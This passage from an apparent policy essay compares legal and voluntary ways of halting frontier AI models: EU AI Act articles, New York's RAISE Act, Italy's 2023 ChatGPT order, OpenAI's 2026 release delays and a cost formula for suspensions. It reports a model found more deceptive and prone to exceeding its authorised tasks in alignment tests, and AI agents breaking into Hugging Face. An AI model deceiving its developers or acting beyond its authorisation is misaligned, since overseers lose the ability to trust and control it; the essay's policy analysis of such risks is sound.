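Secrecy also removes the main advantage of an if-then commitment, which is that everyone knows beforehand what evidence will count. There is good reason to keep the test questions secret, because developers could train their models on them, but the criteria for failing could still be published. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) identifies another weakness: the NSA helps set the threshold, and its director also decides which models have crossed it. The paper proposes that federally funded research centres, which do not depend on AI developers for money, carry out independent assessments, and that the government publish criteria for trusted partners. The agencies would still make the final decisions.

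Others want Congress to make the reviews compulsory. Senator Josh Hawley has a bill that would require the Energy Department to evaluate advanced AI systems, according to Roll Call (2026). A compulsory scheme would burden developers more than a voluntary one, but Congress would have to set out the rules in law, which might make the scheme more predictable for companies.

### What European and New York law requires

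The European Union has a published procedure for restricting a model, and New York's legislature once passed a direct ban on unsafe releases. Italy stopped a chatbot in 2023 under a law unrelated to catastrophic risk. The table compares their key wording.

| Measure | What someone must find | What follows | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | More than 10^25 training operations, so the model is "presumed to have high impact capabilities" | Duties to test the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure | Applies since August 2025 |
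| EU AI Act, Article 90 | "Reason to suspect" a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" | A scientific panel may alert the EU's AI Office, and the European Commission may investigate | Applies since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | That a measure is "necessary and appropriate" | The Commission may request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Applies since August 2026 |
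| New York's RAISE Act, as first passed | "Unreasonable risk of critical harm" | The developer may not deploy the model | Replaced by amendments |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | No test for release | Duties to publish a safety framework and report incidents | Due to take effect in January 2027 |
| Italy's order against ChatGPT | Apparent breaches of data-protection law | A temporary ban on processing data about people in Italy | Ended in April 2023 |

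Under Article 51, a model above a set size is presumed to pose systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risks from the most capable models. The presumption rests on size alone, and the developer bears the burden of proving that its model is an exception. This is an abstract reason for a general measure, but the measure is mild because a model that crosses the threshold can still go on sale.

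Article 90 uses the word "concrete", as German police law does, but sets a much lower standard. The scientific panel needs only "reason to suspect" that a concrete risk exists, and its alert can lead only to an investigation. The alert must state the facts and reasons behind it. A credible report of a bypass might meet this standard as soon as it arrives.

Article 93 allows the Commission to request measures to reduce a risk if its own evaluation of the model has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk. The clause on restriction, withdrawal and recall requires only that the request be necessary and appropriate, although recall is much more severe. EU judges would almost certainly interpret that phrase as requiring proportionality, and so demand at least as much evidence for a recall as for a new safeguard. Although the Act calls these measures requests, the Commission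 can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for ignoring one.

The EU procedure differs most from the American directive in what the developer learns. The Act gives providers the procedural rights in the EU's general rules on product safety checks, so the authorities must state the exact grounds for a measure. They must also normally give the provider at least ten working days to respond before they act. Ten working days from 12 June would have ended on 26 June, the day Mythos 5 came back. This procedure would have been useless if attackers had already been exploiting a serious bypass, which is why there is an exception for urgent cases, though the provider is still entitled to the reasons.

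The RAISE Act, as passed by New York's legislature in June 2025, forbade large developers to deploy a frontier model if this "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from causes such as a biological weapon. "Unreasonable" comes from negligence law, where judges ask whether a sensible person would have taken the risk given its likelihood, its size and the burden of avoiding it. The test did not require a named attacker or a particular bypass, so a strong general argument could have been enough. But the developer would have had to apply the test first, alone, to a question on which experts disagree widely.

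Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to rewrite it, and the amendments followed in March 2026. They removed the ban on unsafe releases and made the law similar to California's SB 53, though with a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. Neither law sets a level of danger at which a release must stop.

On 30 March 2023, Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, without relying on a theory of AI risk. It found that the company had not told people how it used their data, apparently had no legal basis for collecting so much of it to train its models, and did not check users' ages. ChatGPT also sometimes produced false statements about people. Ten days before the order, a fault had exposed some users' conversation titles and payment details to others. OpenAI then blocked ChatGPT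 in Italy.

The evidence was specific, since it concerned one company's conduct and a recent incident, but it was evidence of a different problem. In April the Italian authority published a list of conditions. OpenAI added privacy notices, an age check and a way to object to the use of personal data, and the service returned on 28 April. None of these changes would have stopped anyone from getting help with a weapon. Like the Commerce Department three years later, the authority used the power it had, but it gave its reasons, so OpenAI knew what it had to change.

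### Halts that companies chose

A developer deciding whether to release its own model doesn't have to meet any of these standards, and it can act on weaker evidence because it bears much of the burden itself. OpenAI based two of its 2026 decisions on different kinds of test result.

In August OpenAI paused parts of its work on GPT-6 Astra after determining that the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks could reach the critical grade. This may have been the first time a leading developer publicly slowed a model specifically because of cyber risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Further tests confirmed the suspicion. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

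OpenAI then released it on 3 September, with stronger protections. Selected organisations got the model first and paying customers were to follow within days, but only a small group of trusted testers had access to the most powerful cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The confirmed danger did not extend the delay, because OpenAI's framework bases release on whether the safeguards are adequate for the model's grade. That rule is defensible, but it relies on safeguards that, if Anthropic is right, somebody will probably get past in some narrow way. Under the standard Anthropic thought the government had applied to Fable 5, the first such bypass would be a reason to withdraw Astra too.

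Three and a half weeks later, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported on 28 September that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, gave this as the reason. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

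In this case the danger came from the model's own conduct and did not require a malicious user. Staged access would have been a poor alternative, because classifiers that look for dangerous requests do little about a model that exceeds its instructions on a harmless task. Agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, so the mechanism was no longer hypothetical. The tests did not show that GPT-6.1 Astra would cause a catastrophe, but OpenAI did not need such evidence to halt the release. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so customers waited only weeks.

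One limitation of voluntary halts is that outsiders see only those a company announces. A developer that got the same results and released the model anyway might never disclose them. A company may also benefit from describing a product as too powerful to sell, so a claim that a model is dangerous needs checking as much as a claim that it is safe.

### A mistaken halt and a late one

Officials can also apply the earlier formula for halting a model, *p* > *H* ÷ (*H* + *R*), one day at a time. Suppose that withdrawing a harmless model costs $20 million a day (*H*), and that leaving a dangerous one on the market causes $500 million of expected damage a day (*R*). The threshold is 20 ÷ 520, or about 4 per cent. Officials who read an alarming report and put the probability of danger (*p*) at 10 per cent should suspend the model. If a week of tests then shows that older models can do the same things,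 the probability might fall to 1 per cent, in which case they should lift the suspension.

Cybersecurity complicates this because defenders use the same models as attackers. OpenAI complained that the restrictions on GPT-5.6 kept the best tools from "cyber defenders", among others. If each day without the model also costs $40 million in attacks that defenders would have prevented by fixing flaws, *H* rises to $60 million and the threshold to 60 ÷ 560, or about 11 per cent. The same officials, whose estimate is still 10 per cent, should now leave the model on the market.

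Withdrawing the model from the public while letting defenders keep it would be better still. The June directive cut off both groups. The bypass concerned Fable 5's safeguards, but the government also shut down Mythos 5. Its users, who already had Anthropic's permission to use most of those capabilities, lost access for two weeks. If defenders fix a tenth of the remaining flaws each week, as in the earlier example, losing two weeks leaves 23 per cent more flaws open on any later date (1 ÷ 0.9^2 ≈ 1.23).

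A late halt costs much more when defenders cannot repair the damage. A software company can send a patch to millions of computers overnight, but nobody can protect people exposed to a new pathogen that quickly. If a model could really help someone start a pandemic, *R* might be $10 billion a day even after allowing for the small chance of an attack, and the threshold would fall to 0.2 per cent. But *R* must include only the damage that the halt would prevent, which is very little if attackers can get the same help from another model.

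Officials also have reason to fear halting a model too late more than keeping it suspended too long. A late halt leaves identifiable victims, who may sue and testify before Congress. But if a suspended model would have found the flaw that let thieves steal a hospital's records, the hospital will probably never know. An agency with the power to halt models is therefore likely to keep a halt in place too long, even if politicians were slow to grant that power.

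A time limit would counter that tendency without delaying an urgent order. For example, a law could let officials suspend a model immediately, but the order would expire after ten days unless they showed a judge evidence for extending it. Under that law, the Commerce Department would have had to present its evidence by 22 June, four days before it restored the defenders' access.
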